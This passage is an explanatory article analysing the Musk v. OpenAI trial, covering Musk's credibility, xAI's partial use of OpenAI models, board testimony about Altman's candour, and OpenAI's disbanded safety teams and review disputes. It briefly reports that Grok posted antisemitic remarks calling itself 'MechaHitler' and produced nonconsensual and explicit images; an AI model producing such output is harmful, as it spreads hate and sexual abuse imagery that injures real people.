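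So Musk should have recognized the word "card", even though the word before it was wrong. The exchange is decent evidence that he didn't follow this kind of safety work closely, but it doesn't show how good the work was at either company.

### Did xAI copy OpenAI's models?

Distillation means training a new AI model on the answers of an existing one so that the new model imitates it. This is much cheaper than training a model from scratch, and a developer can distill a competitor's model by asking it many questions and training on the answers.

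On 30 April Savitt asked Musk whether xAI had done this with OpenAI's models. Musk said that AI companies generally did it. Savitt took that answer as a yes, and Musk said, "Partly," according to WIRED's *Elon Musk Seemingly Admits xAI Has Used OpenAI’s Models*. He defended it as "standard practice to use other AIs to validate your AI".

Some coverage made this sound more definite than it was. Stanciuc (2026), in The Next Web, described it as an admission that xAI trains on OpenAI's models. But validating a model can just mean checking its answers against another model's, which is not distillation. The Decoder noted that it remained unclear how much xAI had used OpenAI's models in training, and Musk never gave an amount or named a version of Grok.

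The admission mattered more to the argument about competition than to the one about safety. OpenAI's terms of use forbid customers from using its output to develop competing models, and Musk testified that his company had, in part, done something like that. On safety, it shows only that he was willing to learn from a model whose maker he considered unsafe.

### What did the jurors hear about Grok?

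Jurors heard very little about Musk's own conduct on AI safety. Musk agreed with Savitt that it was important to give AI systems good values. Savitt then asked whether racist or sexist training material could do harm, suggesting that Grok had learned from some. Musk replied that reading something racist or sexist doesn't make a person racist or sexist. Savitt also raised a Colorado law that Musk and xAI had been fighting, which targets discrimination by algorithms.

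The judge's ruling of 29 April kept the more serious incidents involving Grok from the jury. In July 2025 Grok had called itself "MechaHitler" while posting antisemitic remarks on X. Axios pointed out during Musk's testimony that nobody had yet mentioned Grok's racist posts or its nonconsensual images of adults and explicit images of children.

Ars Technica called this a defeat for Musk, who had wanted xAI's safety record kept out altogether. He did lose that argument, but he was spared the worst of the evidence. Lopatto and Robertson noted that the same limit also spared OpenAI, because it covered the company's failure to flag a mass shooter, for which Altman had apologized to a Canadian town.

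Some jurors seem to have wanted to know more. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026) reported that they submitted questions about AI safety and that Gonzalez Rogers refused to let the lawyers answer them. A former OpenAI employee later compared the company with xAI in testimony, but the jury never got a proper account of how Grok had behaved.

Grok would have been an interesting test of Musk's theory. If profit makes AI unsafe, his own company's product was a fair place to look for the damage. Musk could even have used it as evidence for his side, though he probably wouldn't have.

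### The pause letter and the founding of xAI

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI labs to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 the week before. Musk, who had registered a company called X.AI in Nevada on 9 March, was among the first to sign. He announced xAI in July, and in November it introduced Grok as a rival to ChatGPT while he was still warning about the dangers of advanced AI (Fortune, 2023).

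Musk's conduct looks bad, and the obvious reading is that he wanted OpenAI to pause while he caught up. He did not break the terms of the letter, which asked for a pause only on models stronger than GPT-4, and xAI's own test results put the first Grok behind GPT-4. But the GPT-4 threshold supports the cynical reading as much as it helps Musk, because it meant the pause would restrict OpenAI without slowing xAI's effort to catch up.

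In Musk's defense, many of the other signatories, including Stuart Russell, were researchers with no rival company to build, so the proposal was not just a tactic to help his own business. Musk also said when he launched xAI that he would pause advanced AI if he could, but that a pause did not seem realistic. Someone can sincerely want everyone to stop but refuse to stop alone. OpenAI's founders reasoned similarly in 2015, when they set out to build a technology they feared because they expected Google to build it anyway.

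Neither Bloomberg nor Piedmont Exedra mentions the letter in its reports of the cross-examination, so it is unclear whether the jurors heard about it.

### Recruiting from OpenAI

In 2017, while still on OpenAI's board, Musk hired Andrej Karpathy, one of its leading researchers, to run Tesla's computer vision work. He told colleagues in an email that Karpathy was arguably second in the world in the field, after Sutskever, and that people at OpenAI were "gonna want to kill me but it had to be done". In another email, he told a Neuralink executive that he had "no problem if you pitch people at OpenAI to work at Neuralink".

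A director owes a duty of loyalty to the organization he helps govern. Savitt asked whether Musk should have encouraged Karpathy to stay at OpenAI. "I believe it's a free world," Musk replied, and he said people should be able to work where they like. He complained that Savitt was misstating the Neuralink email. He said it had only allowed recruiting from OpenAI on the same terms as from any other company, including Tesla and SpaceX.

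When Molo later gave him a chance to say more, Musk testified that he had not asked Karpathy to leave and had hired him only after hearing that he was leaving. As far as he knew, Neuralink had taken nobody from OpenAI, and he didn't think he had seriously recruited anyone else for Tesla, according to The Verge's *Musk insists he wasn’t kneecapping OpenAI*.

If that is right, the damage was limited to one researcher, though a very good one. But Musk's email is hard to reconcile with the claim that Karpathy was leaving anyway. Musk wrote that people would want to kill him over the hire, a reaction that would be unlikely if Karpathy had already resigned, and "it had to be done" suggests that Musk was describing a choice. Musk made his last quarterly donation in May of the same year. He said that, as far as he knew, OpenAI had not gone short of anything critical as a result.

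Karpathy later advised Musk about OpenAI, his former employer. In emails that Savitt showed the jury, Karpathy wrote that OpenAI was burning cash, could not compete with Google under its existing funding model, and might do best to attach itself to Tesla.

### The "jackass" meeting

In his opening statement Savitt had said that Musk called OpenAI's safety employees "jackasses". The testimony behind this concerned one employee and one meeting.

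The employee was Joshua Achiam, who had joined OpenAI as an intern in September 2017 and become a full-time researcher that December. By the time of the trial he was its "chief futurist". He testified on 13 May, the last day of evidence, about the meeting in February 2018 at which Musk told the staff he was leaving the board. Some 50 or 60 people attended, nearly the whole staff.

According to Achiam's account in Piedmont Exedra, Musk said Tesla would speed up its AI work and probably compete with OpenAI for engineers, which created a conflict. He also said he was unhappy with OpenAI's progress against Google's DeepMind and wanted to go his own way to move faster. Several members of the safety staff asked what would happen if he set off a race to AGI. Achiam also told Musk that such a race was an "unsafe proposition", because people knew too little about AGI and it would be reckless to build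 it before making sure it was safe. Achiam said Musk became defensive and called him a jackass.

Early in the trial, Molo had asked Musk whether he had ever called an OpenAI employee a jackass, and Musk said "it's possible", according to WIRED's *OpenAI Brings Its Ass to Court*. Lopatto (2026) recalled him saying that he might have told someone, in a friendly way, "don't be a jackass", but had not called anyone a jackass. The Verge (2026) summarized his answer as a denial that the incident took place. The three reports are consistent if Musk accepted that he might have used the word but denied using it as an insult.

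When Musk's side suggested that Musk might have been trying to push Achiam out of his comfort zone, Achiam said, "I think he was just upset that he had been challenged."

Alexandra Eynon, one of Musk's lawyers, got him to agree that his equity in OpenAI had been worth more than $10 million. But he also had a trophy that his colleagues had given him at the next staff meeting, a small golden statue of the back half of a donkey, inscribed "Never stop being a jackass for safety". Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the rival company Anthropic, presented it.

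The trophy is better evidence than anyone's memory, since Achiam's colleagues had it made soon after the meeting and years before the lawsuit. It makes a flat denial very hard to believe, though it doesn't show what tone Musk used. The jurors heard about the trophy but never saw it. 爱范儿's *那个当面把马斯克怼到破防的刺头，也离开 OpenAI 了* (2026), a Chinese article about Achiam's departure from OpenAI this summer, reports that when OpenAI's lawyer Bradley Wilson offered it to the court, Gonzalez Rogers said, "I don't want it." Musk's lawyer Marc Toberoff told WIRED that the trophy was irrelevant and prejudicial.

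The conversation before the insult is more damaging than the insult itself, though the insult got the attention. According to Achiam, Musk left because he wanted to go faster, and he brushed off the people who asked whether that was safe. Musk testified that he left because of trouble at SpaceX and Tesla, and that Tesla was so close to bankruptcy that he was sleeping at the factory, Piedmont Exedra reported. Both reasons may be true. Musk could also have seen going faster as safer, since he thought the worst outcome was Google getting there first.

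Achiam objected to racing itself, and his objection applied equally to his employer. OpenAI was in the same race in 2018 and has been in it ever since.

### Posts and messages about his motives

Savitt also used Musk's messages to argue that he cared most about beating Google. In 2016, during OpenAI's first year, Musk wrote to associates at Neuralink that DeepMind was moving very fast and that he feared OpenAI would stay behind. He wrote that making OpenAI a nonprofit might have been "the wrong move" because the sense of urgency was lower. Musk told the jury that he had been "simply speculating".

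This is one of the most useful documents OpenAI had. Musk argued at trial that the pressure for profit makes people hurry, but in this 2016 document he complained that a nonprofit was not hurrying enough. Unlike most of the evidence about his conduct, it also dates from the period when he was making his donations.

In other messages from around the time he left OpenAI, Musk told Gabe Newell, the head of the video game company Valve, that he had lost confidence in OpenAI as a counterweight to DeepMind and would try to provide one through Tesla. He also asked Shivon Zilis to stay "close and friendly" with OpenAI so that he would keep getting information. She did, and passed on news, including its plans for a for-profit.

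Savitt asked whether Musk had ever posted about AI regulation, and Musk said he didn't know off the top of his head. He could have cited his August 2024 post on X saying that California should probably pass SB 1047. The bill, which OpenAI opposed, would have required developers of the most powerful models to take safety precautions. Savitt also asked whether Musk had talked about AI safety with President Trump, whose AI adviser, David Sacks, had worked with Musk at PayPal.

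In February 2025, Musk and several for-profit investors bid $97.4 billion for OpenAI's assets. Savitt brought up the bid on 30 April to suggest that Musk would have run the assets as a business. Atkins (2026) reports in *OpenAI Judge Pauses Trial To Probe Musk Attys On $97B Bid* that Musk's lawyers failed to object to a document during this questioning and so opened the door to much more evidence about the offer. In its counterclaims, OpenAI (2025) had called the offer a "sham bid" and one of a series of attacks that included campaigns to Musk's more than 200 million followers on X.

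Musk's bid differed from a theft because the buyer would have paid the charity. But the technology would still have gone to private investors, which is much of what he accused Altman and Brockman of arranging.

### Does it matter whether Musk was a hypocrite?

Nothing that xAI did could show whether OpenAI had kept a promise about Musk's gifts, or that OpenAI was careful. Similarly, if the owner of a tobacco company gives money to a lung cancer charity and the directors spend it on a hotel, they have misspent the money even though the donor is a hypocrite.

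Musk's conduct mattered because much of his case depended on his word. No document set out the conditions he said he had attached to his donations, so the jurors had to decide whether he had them in mind at the time or came up with them later. He said that profit makes AI unsafe while running a for-profit AI company himself, which gave the jurors a reason to question his account.

How much Musk's conduct weakens his safety argument depends on when it happened. He founded xAI about six years after his last quarterly donation to OpenAI, and people change their minds in that time, especially after falling out with their partners. The 2016 email and the hiring of Karpathy happened closer to the donations, so they are better evidence of what he was thinking when he made them.

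Musk's gifts to OpenAI are also part of his conduct, and they count in his favour. He reminded the jury that he could have founded it as a business, and he chose not to. That choice cost him more than talking about safety did. It doesn't prove that he set any conditions, but it is difficult to explain if he only ever wanted to get richer.

On balance, OpenAI's evidence hurt Musk's credibility as a spokesman for AI safety more than it hurt his claim about the charity. It showed that he was willing to race to build AI and didn't apply his rule about profit to himself, but not that his fear of AI was fake. Gonzalez Rogers made the point about xAI herself while the jury was out of the room, but she still let the jurors consider his claims.

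### The "unclean hands" defence

The doctrine of unclean hands was the one way OpenAI could use Musk's behaviour as a legal defence. Law360 reported that OpenAI based this defence on Musk's efforts to hire away its employees for a rival AI business.

The defence requires misconduct closely connected to the claim, so Grok's posts and the insult to Achiam would not have been enough by themselves. Musk's recruiting was more relevant because he was a director of the charity he now said he was protecting, but hiring Karpathy had little to do with how OpenAI later used Musk's donations. The defence also fitted poorly with the remedy he sought, because he had pledged any money recovered to the charity. If the court had rejected his claim because of his misconduct, the charity would have borne the loss.

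The jurors never had to consider any of this, because they had already found that he sued too late.

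## Did OpenAI keep its safety commitments?

In the second and third weeks of the trial, jurors heard about OpenAI's safety record from people who had worked on safety at the company, run its technology or sat on its board. Much of their testimony was critical of Altman, and jurors could believe it even if they distrusted Musk.

In April 2018, two months after Musk left the board, OpenAI published a charter that committed it to "the research required to make AGI safe". It later set up the Deployment Safety Board, an internal body meant to review models before release. In July 2023 it created the Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI much smarter than themselves, and promised the team 20 percent of the computing power OpenAI had secured by then.

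### The end of two safety teams

Rosie Campbell worked on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, which studied the risks of AGI and how to reduce them. She testified on 7 May that OpenAI had shifted its focus from research toward commercial products while she was there. Piedmont Exedra reported that her team worried particularly about "concentrations of power", in which a few companies control a disproportionate share of AI capability.

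OpenAI closed the team in 2024 and offered its members other jobs in the company. Campbell saw none that would let her do the work she wanted, so she left. She told the jury it would be "difficult to achieve the mission without that kind of work".

OpenAI disbanded the Superalignment team in May 2024, within days of the resignations of its two leaders, Sutskever and Jan Leike. It disbanded the AGI Readiness team in October, when Miles Brundage, the team's senior adviser, announced that he was leaving. Piedmont Exedra instead dates both closures to the end of 2024.

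The end of Superalignment is the more serious of the two closures because OpenAI had promised the team a measurable amount of computing power. Former staff told reporters that the team never received it. OpenAI had also given the team four years to solve its problem, but disbanded it after ten months. Leike wrote as he left that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". If the former staff are right, this is the clearest case of OpenAI breaking a public commitment on safety. The jurors heard about the closure from Campbell, who had worked on the other team that OpenAI closed.

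OpenAI answered that it still had many people working on safety. Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University who joined OpenAI's board in August 2024, put the number at about 200. According to KTVU's *Live updates*, he listed teams that build guardrails, prepare for severe risks, write the rules for models' behaviour and investigate misuse. "It has not been my experience that OpenAI has prioritized profit over safety," he said. Wang reported that Joshua Achiam, the researcher Musk had called a jackass, also testified that the company was deeply committed to safety.

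Kolter is an expert and chairs the board committee that oversees safety, so he has a good view of the work but was partly judging his own. He joined after the episodes that most troubled the earlier directors. The headcount also doesn't show which problems the 200 people work on. Guardrails keep today's chatbots from helping criminals, whereas Superalignment was preparing for systems that might outsmart the people supervising them. A company could employ hundreds of people on guardrails and almost nobody on the second problem, which is more closely related to the risk of extinction.

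Campbell also helped OpenAI by rating its approach to safety above xAI's. That was embarrassing for Musk, but OpenAI could be more careful than xAI and still have done less than it promised.

### Could donations have paid for safe AGI?

On cross-examination, OpenAI's side asked Campbell whether she understood that developing AI took huge amounts of computing power, like that supplied by Microsoft. She agreed that commercial products needed it, but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission".

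The charter supports both of them. OpenAI wrote that it would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others build safe AGI, which a modest research charity could do. But it also wrote that safety advocacy alone would not be enough, and that to have any influence it had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities," which requires a great many chips.

Altman took the second view, testifying that a for-profit structure was the only way to raise the money for AI that was both powerful and safe, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*. The founders had made much the same argument among themselves in 2017. Molo pointed out that Stanford University had raised more than $3 billion in a single year, and suggested that OpenAI could have asked for donations too. Altman replied that he did not believe he could have done anything to put much more than $200 billion into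 a nonprofit.

Molo's comparison with Stanford has some merit. A charity raising $3 billion a year would have collected $15 billion between 2019 and 2023. Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* reports that Microsoft invested $13 billion over the same period. But Stanford has had more than a century to build up wealthy, grateful alumni. Altman was probably right that OpenAI could not have raised $3 billion a year from donors, who gave it about $133 million over five years. It would have needed more than a hundred times that annual average.

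That is a good reason to have a for-profit subsidiary, which Musk said he could accept, but it doesn't excuse skipping a safety review, because reviewing a model costs very little compared with training it.

### Two disputes over the Deployment Safety Board

Two complaints about safety reviews involve different models, about a year apart, and different kinds of fault, though accounts of the trial sometimes treat them as one.

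The earlier episode was a test in India around the end of 2022, when Microsoft let people use a version of GPT-4 through its search engine, Bing, before the Deployment Safety Board had reviewed it. Campbell told the jury about the test but said she did not think the model was very dangerous. Her concession weakens the episode as evidence of harm. It does little to defend OpenAI's procedures, because a review is supposed to find out whether a model is dangerous before the public gets it. The test also raises the question of how much control OpenAI had over what Microsoft, its largest investor, did with its models.

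The later dispute concerns GPT-4 Turbo, a cheaper and faster version of GPT-4 that OpenAI announced on 6 November 2023. The main witness was Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, who now runs a competitor, Thinking Machines Lab. In recorded testimony that the jury saw on 6 May, she said Altman had told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to bypass the safety board. Altman's statement was incorrect, according to Futurism's *Under Oath*. Sutskever had described the same dispute in a memo for the company's board, naming the model as GPT-4 Turbo and the lawyer as Jason Kwon.

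People in India used a model before its review, whereas the complaint about GPT-4 Turbo is that Altman said something false about whether a review was necessary. It is unclear whether GPT-4 Turbo skipped one. In a deposition (sworn questioning before the trial) on 1 October 2025, Sarah Eddy, one of OpenAI's lawyers, asked Sutskever whether the model had gone through the safety board. He did not know and had never asked Kwon about it. He also admitted that he had not really known whether Altman was for or against a review. His information had come from Murati.

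At trial, Molo asked David Schizer, his expert on nonprofits, to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that none was required. Schizer said no board could accept such conduct, even if the model turned out to be safe. That is sensible advice for boards, but an expert's opinion about assumed facts does not prove them. Murati's testimony supports the claim about the false statement. Whether the model was released without a review was uncertain, and Molo needed other evidence to prove it.

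Helen Toner, a former director, had a low opinion of the reviews, which the directors had been relying on to judge whether a model was fit for release. She said that making AI models was "more like alchemy than chemistry", so nobody had a clear-cut way to test for safety, Lopatto (2026) reported. She said the safety board's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time.

OpenAI answered that anyone can now read its rules. Its Preparedness Framework sets out how it tests for severe dangers, such as help with making biological weapons, and what safeguards it requires before release. It also publishes test results for its models. Savitt asked Musk whether he had ever looked at the company's public safety documents, and Musk replied, "I don't think it has credibility."

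That answer was lazy, because published rules and results give outsiders something to check. The framework's weakness is that OpenAI can rewrite it. In an April 2025 revision, the company said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Russell described this kind of pressure to the jury when he spoke of a race to AGI.

### Why did the board dismiss Altman?

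On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. The four were Sutskever, Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, the head of the question-and-answer site Quora. Altman was back within a week. Musk's lawyers used the episode to argue that a charity's board had tried to supervise its chief executive but could not.

McCauley, a technology entrepreneur, joined the board in November 2018. In recorded testimony she said she had been "cautiously optimistic" about a structure she thought could resist pressure from investors. But the structure depended on executives keeping the board informed, and she came to have "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". She listed "buckets of concerns", including lies, resistance to oversight and complaints from senior staff. She also said the board was hearing about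 a "toxic culture" in which other people copied Altman's dishonesty.

Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University, gave similar reasons. She testified that there was "no one single cause" but a pattern involving "his honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight", Ortutay and O'Brien reported. She had already accused Altman of repeated dishonesty in an interview covered by Fortune (2024). She said the directors learned about the release of ChatGPT from Twitter, and that Altman had several times given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes.

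Shivon Zilis, who was on the board when ChatGPT came out, backed Toner's account of the release. She said the board had "voiced extreme concern" that it happened "without any semblance of board communication", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Jurors might have discounted this because of her ties to Musk if Toner had not given the same account two years earlier.

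Zilis was also uneasy about a proposal that OpenAI buy a large amount of energy from Helion, a nuclear fusion company that had not yet shown it could produce power at scale. She called the deal "super out of left field", Wang reported. Altman and Brockman had both invested in Helion, but they had disclosed their interests and did not vote on the deal, so her complaint was about their judgment, not concealment.

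Sutskever provided the longest list of accusations. He confirmed on the stand that he had written a memo to the board accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) gives its length as 52 pages. Sutskever probably spent less than a year gathering the proof. In his deposition, he said he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, and that he wrote the memo after one or more of the independent directors asked him for supporting screenshots. He sent the memo in a form that would disappear, and did not show it to Altman because he thought Altman "would just find a way to make [the discussions about removing him] disappear".

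The memo is weaker than its length suggests. Sutskever said that most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. She also told him she had heard from another executive that Altman had been pushed out of his previous job, at the start-up investor Y Combinator, and Sutskever repeated the claim. He did not check with that executive or the other people he named, saying it "didn't occur to me". He said the experience taught him "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

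As a result, the witnesses against Altman were less independent than they seemed. Murati supplied much of the material in Sutskever's memo, which went to Toner and McCauley, so their accounts are not evidence that all four separately caught Altman lying about the same things. The best evidence is what they experienced directly, namely what Altman told Murati about the lawyers and what he failed to tell the directors about ChatGPT.

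Altman denied deceiving anyone. He told the jury that he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson" and that he regretted "misunderstandings" with the board. He accepted that there had been "a breakdown of trust" and "a big difference of opinion". When Molo asked about McCauley's accusation of a toxic culture of lying, Altman said he was not aware of it "in those words".

The law firm WilmerHale investigated Sam Altman's dismissal for OpenAI's new board, though the judge did not let the jury hear about the investigation. According to a summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm found that the old board had lost trust in Altman and had not acted out of concern about product safety or security, and that his conduct did not require his removal. OpenAI never published the full report, but the summary still makes it hard to argue that the board dismissed Altman over unsafe products.

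A board that cannot trust its chief executive cannot supervise safety well. The directors did not test models themselves, and they knew only what people in the company told them. According to Wang, Sutskever testified that Altman's conduct did not help create the right environment for developing AI safely.

### Did the nonprofit really control the company?

The aftermath of the dismissal was better evidence for Musk than the reasons for it. Savitt had told the jury that the nonprofit remained in control of OpenAI. In November 2023 its directors used their strongest power, firing the chief executive, and most of them lost their seats within days.

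Many employees threatened to leave. McCauley heard that Altman and Brockman were calling them to say, "There's been an evil coup." Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that his company had planned to hire Altman and other OpenAI staff if necessary. He denied demanding Altman's return and said he had been trying to stabilize OpenAI. Microsoft's readiness to hire the staff gave it considerable influence even without a demand. Musk's lawyer Marc Toberoff told reporters that Microsoft had been instrumental in bringing Altman back and in choosing the new board.

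Even Altman's critics inside the company wanted him back. Murati had complained of him "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", and said he was "creating chaos". (Bloomberg Government attributes the chaos to Musk, but he had left the board before she joined the company.) But she thought OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart", so she pressed the directors to justify the dismissal more fully and wanted Altman to remain chief executive. Sutskever signed a letter calling for Altman's return, and told the jury that he had not wanted the company to be destroyed.

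Sutskever said in his deposition that the executives told the board OpenAI would collapse without Altman, and that its collapse would be inconsistent with the mission. Toner answered that it could be consistent. Sutskever disagreed, and her answer must have sounded outrageous to people whose jobs and shares were at stake, but it follows from the structure that OpenAI's founders chose. Schizer told the jury that a nonprofit exists to pursue its mission and has no owners to enrich. If its directors may never risk the company for the sake of the mission, the nonprofit does not control the company.

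California Insider reported that jurors heard about a podcast interview in which Altman said the board could legally fire him but that "in practice it didn't quite work". In the interview, he called this a "governance failure". When Savitt questioned him again, Altman clarified that the board had technically fired him.

OpenAI could reply that the directors simply did a poor job. Sutskever said in his deposition that the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced, and in court he called the dismissal a "Hail Mary". Within a day or two of removing Altman, the board was discussing a merger with OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. The talks were brief but did not suggest careful planning. A board that removes a popular chief executive without preparing staff or investors might fail at any company, whoever owns it.

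This explains the board's defeat in November 2023 quite well, but it also suggests that a future board would find it at least as hard to stop Altman on safety grounds. That board would face the same employees, whose shares would be worth even more, and investors with more to lose. Campbell also said she was worried that the new directors did not have "the same kind of safety experience" as those who left.

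Altman gave the jury one reason to think safety could still come first. He testified that Microsoft could sell only what OpenAI itself chose to sell, alone or with other partners. If OpenAI held back research because it was unsafe, Microsoft would not get it either. That is a useful protection if OpenAI's leaders are willing to hold back unsafe research.

### Schizer and the $200 billion charity

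Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, had spent three years running a nonprofit with more than a thousand employees. His job was to compare OpenAI's conduct with normal practice at nonprofits, assuming the facts were as Molo described them. He charged $1,500 an hour and estimated that he had earned between $300,000 and $375,000.

He said that choosing and evaluating the chief executive was among a nonprofit board's most important duties, and that a board could appropriately dismiss one who was not advancing the mission. He thought it unacceptable for a chief executive to give the board incomplete or unreliable information. He also criticized the $10 billion Microsoft deal of 2023 and the 2025 recapitalization, saying the nonprofit had given up significant value each time without properly assessing what it got in return.

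Randall Jackson, one of Microsoft's lawyers, objected that Schizer knew nothing about AI and could not put a value on OpenAI's technology. Schizer replied that he did not need to understand AI to know what a nonprofit's board is supposed to do. Jackson then pointed to the nonprofit's stake in the company, worth an estimated $200 billion, and asked whether the nonprofit lacked the money to pursue any part of its mission. Schizer answered that it could have had more with a more diligent board.

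OpenAI called three experts in reply. Daniel Hemel, a law professor at New York University, found that 92 percent of the 100 largest American charities had for-profit subsidiaries. He said that most of the nonprofits he examined had less control over their subsidiaries than OpenAI's nonprofit has over its own. He also said that a subsidiary can be far larger than its parent, and gave the example of the Hershey chocolate company, which belongs to a trust that runs a school for poor children. John Coates of Harvard Law School said Schizer was repeatedly wrong and had sometimes done no calculations to support his opinions. Louis Dudney, a forensic accountant, traced Musk's donations and testified that OpenAI had spent all of them on its mission.

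Hemel's comparison is an answer to the objection that a charity should not own a big business. It is less useful on safety, because a chocolate maker has no need to delay products for fear of endangering humanity. A board that only has to collect dividends can leave its subsidiary alone most of the time, but OpenAI's board was supposed to be able to stop its subsidiary from doing something profitable.

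Coates was right that Schizer needed numbers. But Jackson's $200 billion does not show whether the nonprofit got a fair deal either, which depends on its share of the company. At a valuation of $852 billion, each percentage point is worth about $8.5 billion, so even a slightly better bargain would have given the charity billions more. The nonprofit owns only about a quarter of the company and controls it mainly through its power to choose the directors.

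Most of those directors also sit on the nonprofit's board. Bret Taylor, who testified on 11 and 12 May, chairs both the company's board and the OpenAI Foundation. He could have been an important witness on how the nonprofit says no to the business, but press reports focused on his account of the bid that Musk's consortium made for OpenAI's assets in February 2025. "I was surprised," he said, because an offer by for-profit investors to buy the nonprofit "felt contradictory to the spirit of the lawsuit", Hairsine reported for the German broadcaster DW. This was a fair criticism of Musk, but it didn't address whether OpenAI had been careful.

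### What happened outside the jury's hearing?

In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees asked the court to consider a brief supporting Musk's case, filed by Harvard Law School professor Lawrence Lessig. The former employees argued that the nonprofit's control was essential to the mission and that removing it would be a betrayal. One of them called Altman "a person of low integrity" and said he had lied to staff about how much he knew of agreements that stopped departing employees from ever criticizing the company.

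Campbell was one of the twelve, so she had already taken a side on the structure by the time she testified. That does not make her testimony untrue, and some of what she said in court helped OpenAI.

The brief also opposed a plan that OpenAI soon changed. In early 2025 the company intended to end the nonprofit's control over the business, but in May it announced that the nonprofit would keep control. The former employees could reasonably claim that the pressure had worked, though Musk continued his suit.

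That April, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, refused to join Musk's lawsuit. His office said it did not see how the suit served the public interest. The refusal was not a finding in OpenAI's favour, since Bonta was still examining the company's plans.

Bonta and his counterpart in Delaware, Kathy Jennings, let the recapitalization go ahead in October 2025 after OpenAI accepted conditions. Several concerned safety:

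- On questions of safety and security, the directors of OpenAI Group PBC must consider only the mission, and not the financial interests of shareholders.
- The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can require the company to take precautions, and can halt the release of a model.
- The committee's chair, Kolter, sits on the nonprofit's board but not on the company's, although he may observe the company's board meetings.
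- The nonprofit keeps the power to appoint and remove the company's directors.
- Within a year, at least two of the nonprofit's directors, including Kolter, had to be people who did not sit on the company's board.

These conditions are stronger than the old board's safeguards. The Deployment Safety Board was an internal arrangement and the charter was a statement of principles, while OpenAI made its 2025 commitments to two state officials who can go to court. But the last condition is modest, since two directors are a small minority, and the committee has to be willing to use its power against a company whose board includes most of the committee's colleagues.

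The judge had limited what OpenAI could tell the jury about the attorneys general, but Eddy said in her closing argument that both oversaw the Foundation. OpenAI could have presented the conditions as proof that the mission was now secure, while Musk could have presented them as a sign that two states had doubted it was secure before.

### Breach of charitable purpose or poor process?

OpenAI did not keep all its safety commitments. It gave up on Superalignment within a year, and it let a partner make a model available to the public before OpenAI's safety board had reviewed it. Its directors also had good reason to complain that Altman did not keep them properly informed. The claim that OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo without a review is unproven.

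These failures are harder to treat as a breach of charitable trust, because the purpose clause in OpenAI's certificate does not mention safety. A company that releases a model too early is still developing and distributing AI, even if it does so carelessly. So the claim still depended on whether Musk had given his money specifically for safe AI.

Dudney's evidence made this even harder. If OpenAI had spent all of Musk's donations on its mission years earlier, it did not misuse them by closing a team in 2024. Musk's better argument was that his money had helped create technology and a reputation that belonged to the charity, and that the for-profit later used these to make other people rich. Schizer's criticism of the Microsoft deal supports that argument, but it concerns money rather than safety.

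Campbell's testimony comes closest to linking safety to OpenAI's purpose. She described a gradual change in what the organization was for, and if that change had gone far enough, it would be a breach and not just bad management. But OpenAI still employs many people on safety, and she could not show that products had replaced the mission when the company said they were paying for it. Jurors would have needed internal records showing that OpenAI moved money and computing power from safety to products, or that managers overruled safety staff to meet a commercial deadline. The main press accounts of the testimony describe no evidence that direct.

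The evidence would have fitted a claim for breach of fiduciary duty better. Directors and officers owe an organization duties of care and loyalty, and a chief executive who misleads his board about a safety review may well violate them. Musk had brought such a claim, but Gonzalez Rogers dismissed it in May 2025, a year before the jury heard evidence from Toner, McCauley and Murati.

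## Why did the case end on a deadline?

The jurors first had to decide whether Elon Musk had sued in time, though lawyers for both sides spent most of their closing arguments on 14 May on whether Sam Altman was honest and what Musk had really wanted. Gonzalez Rogers had written in April that if the jurors found Musk had sued too late, it was "highly likely" she would accept the finding and rule for the defendants, according to CP24's *Lawyers for Elon Musk and OpenAI make their final case* (2026), a reprint of an AP report.

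### The closing arguments

Molo attacked Altman's honesty. He told jurors that five people who had known Altman for years had called him a liar under oath: Musk, Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley. He asked the jurors whether they would cross a deep chasm on a bridge built on "Sam Altman's version of truth", Local News Matters reported. He said the defendants could not win unless the jurors believed Altman.

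The list was a little weaker than it sounded, since one of the five people on it was Musk, who was suing Altman. The defendants could also win without relying on Altman, because a defence based on dates depended mostly on what Musk had read, written and done.

Molo argued that Musk's $38 million gift was specifically for the pursuit of safe AI for humanity's benefit, not for charity in general. Musk, Altman and Brockman had never signed a contract saying so, so Molo asked jurors to find evidence of a trust in OpenAI's certificate of incorporation, its website, the founders' emails and even press interviews.

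Bloomberg Government reported that he also accused OpenAI's leaders of enriching themselves while failing to open-source their technology or prioritize safety, as the founding charter required. The safety requirement matches OpenAI's 2018 charter, published after Musk had left the board, but not the 2015 certificate.

Molo argued that the nonprofit's $200 billion stake was no defense. A robber who takes $1 million from a bank, he said, cannot excuse the theft by pointing out that he left $100 million behind. He added that the OpenAI Foundation had hired employees only a month before the trial and mostly made grants instead of doing AI research. His analogy understated his case, because the robber leaves about 99 percent of the money, while the Foundation kept only about a quarter of the company.

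Molo wrongly told jurors that Musk was not asking for money. Musk had given up damages for himself, but he still wanted the defendants to pay billions to the charity. With the jury out of the room, Gonzalez Rogers told Molo to retract the statement or "drop your claim for billions of dollars", and she later corrected it for the jurors. When Molo said it was ironic to dwell on his misstatement rather than Altman's alleged lying, she replied that "this entire trial is a giant irony", according to Local News Matters' *The jury leaves us hanging*.

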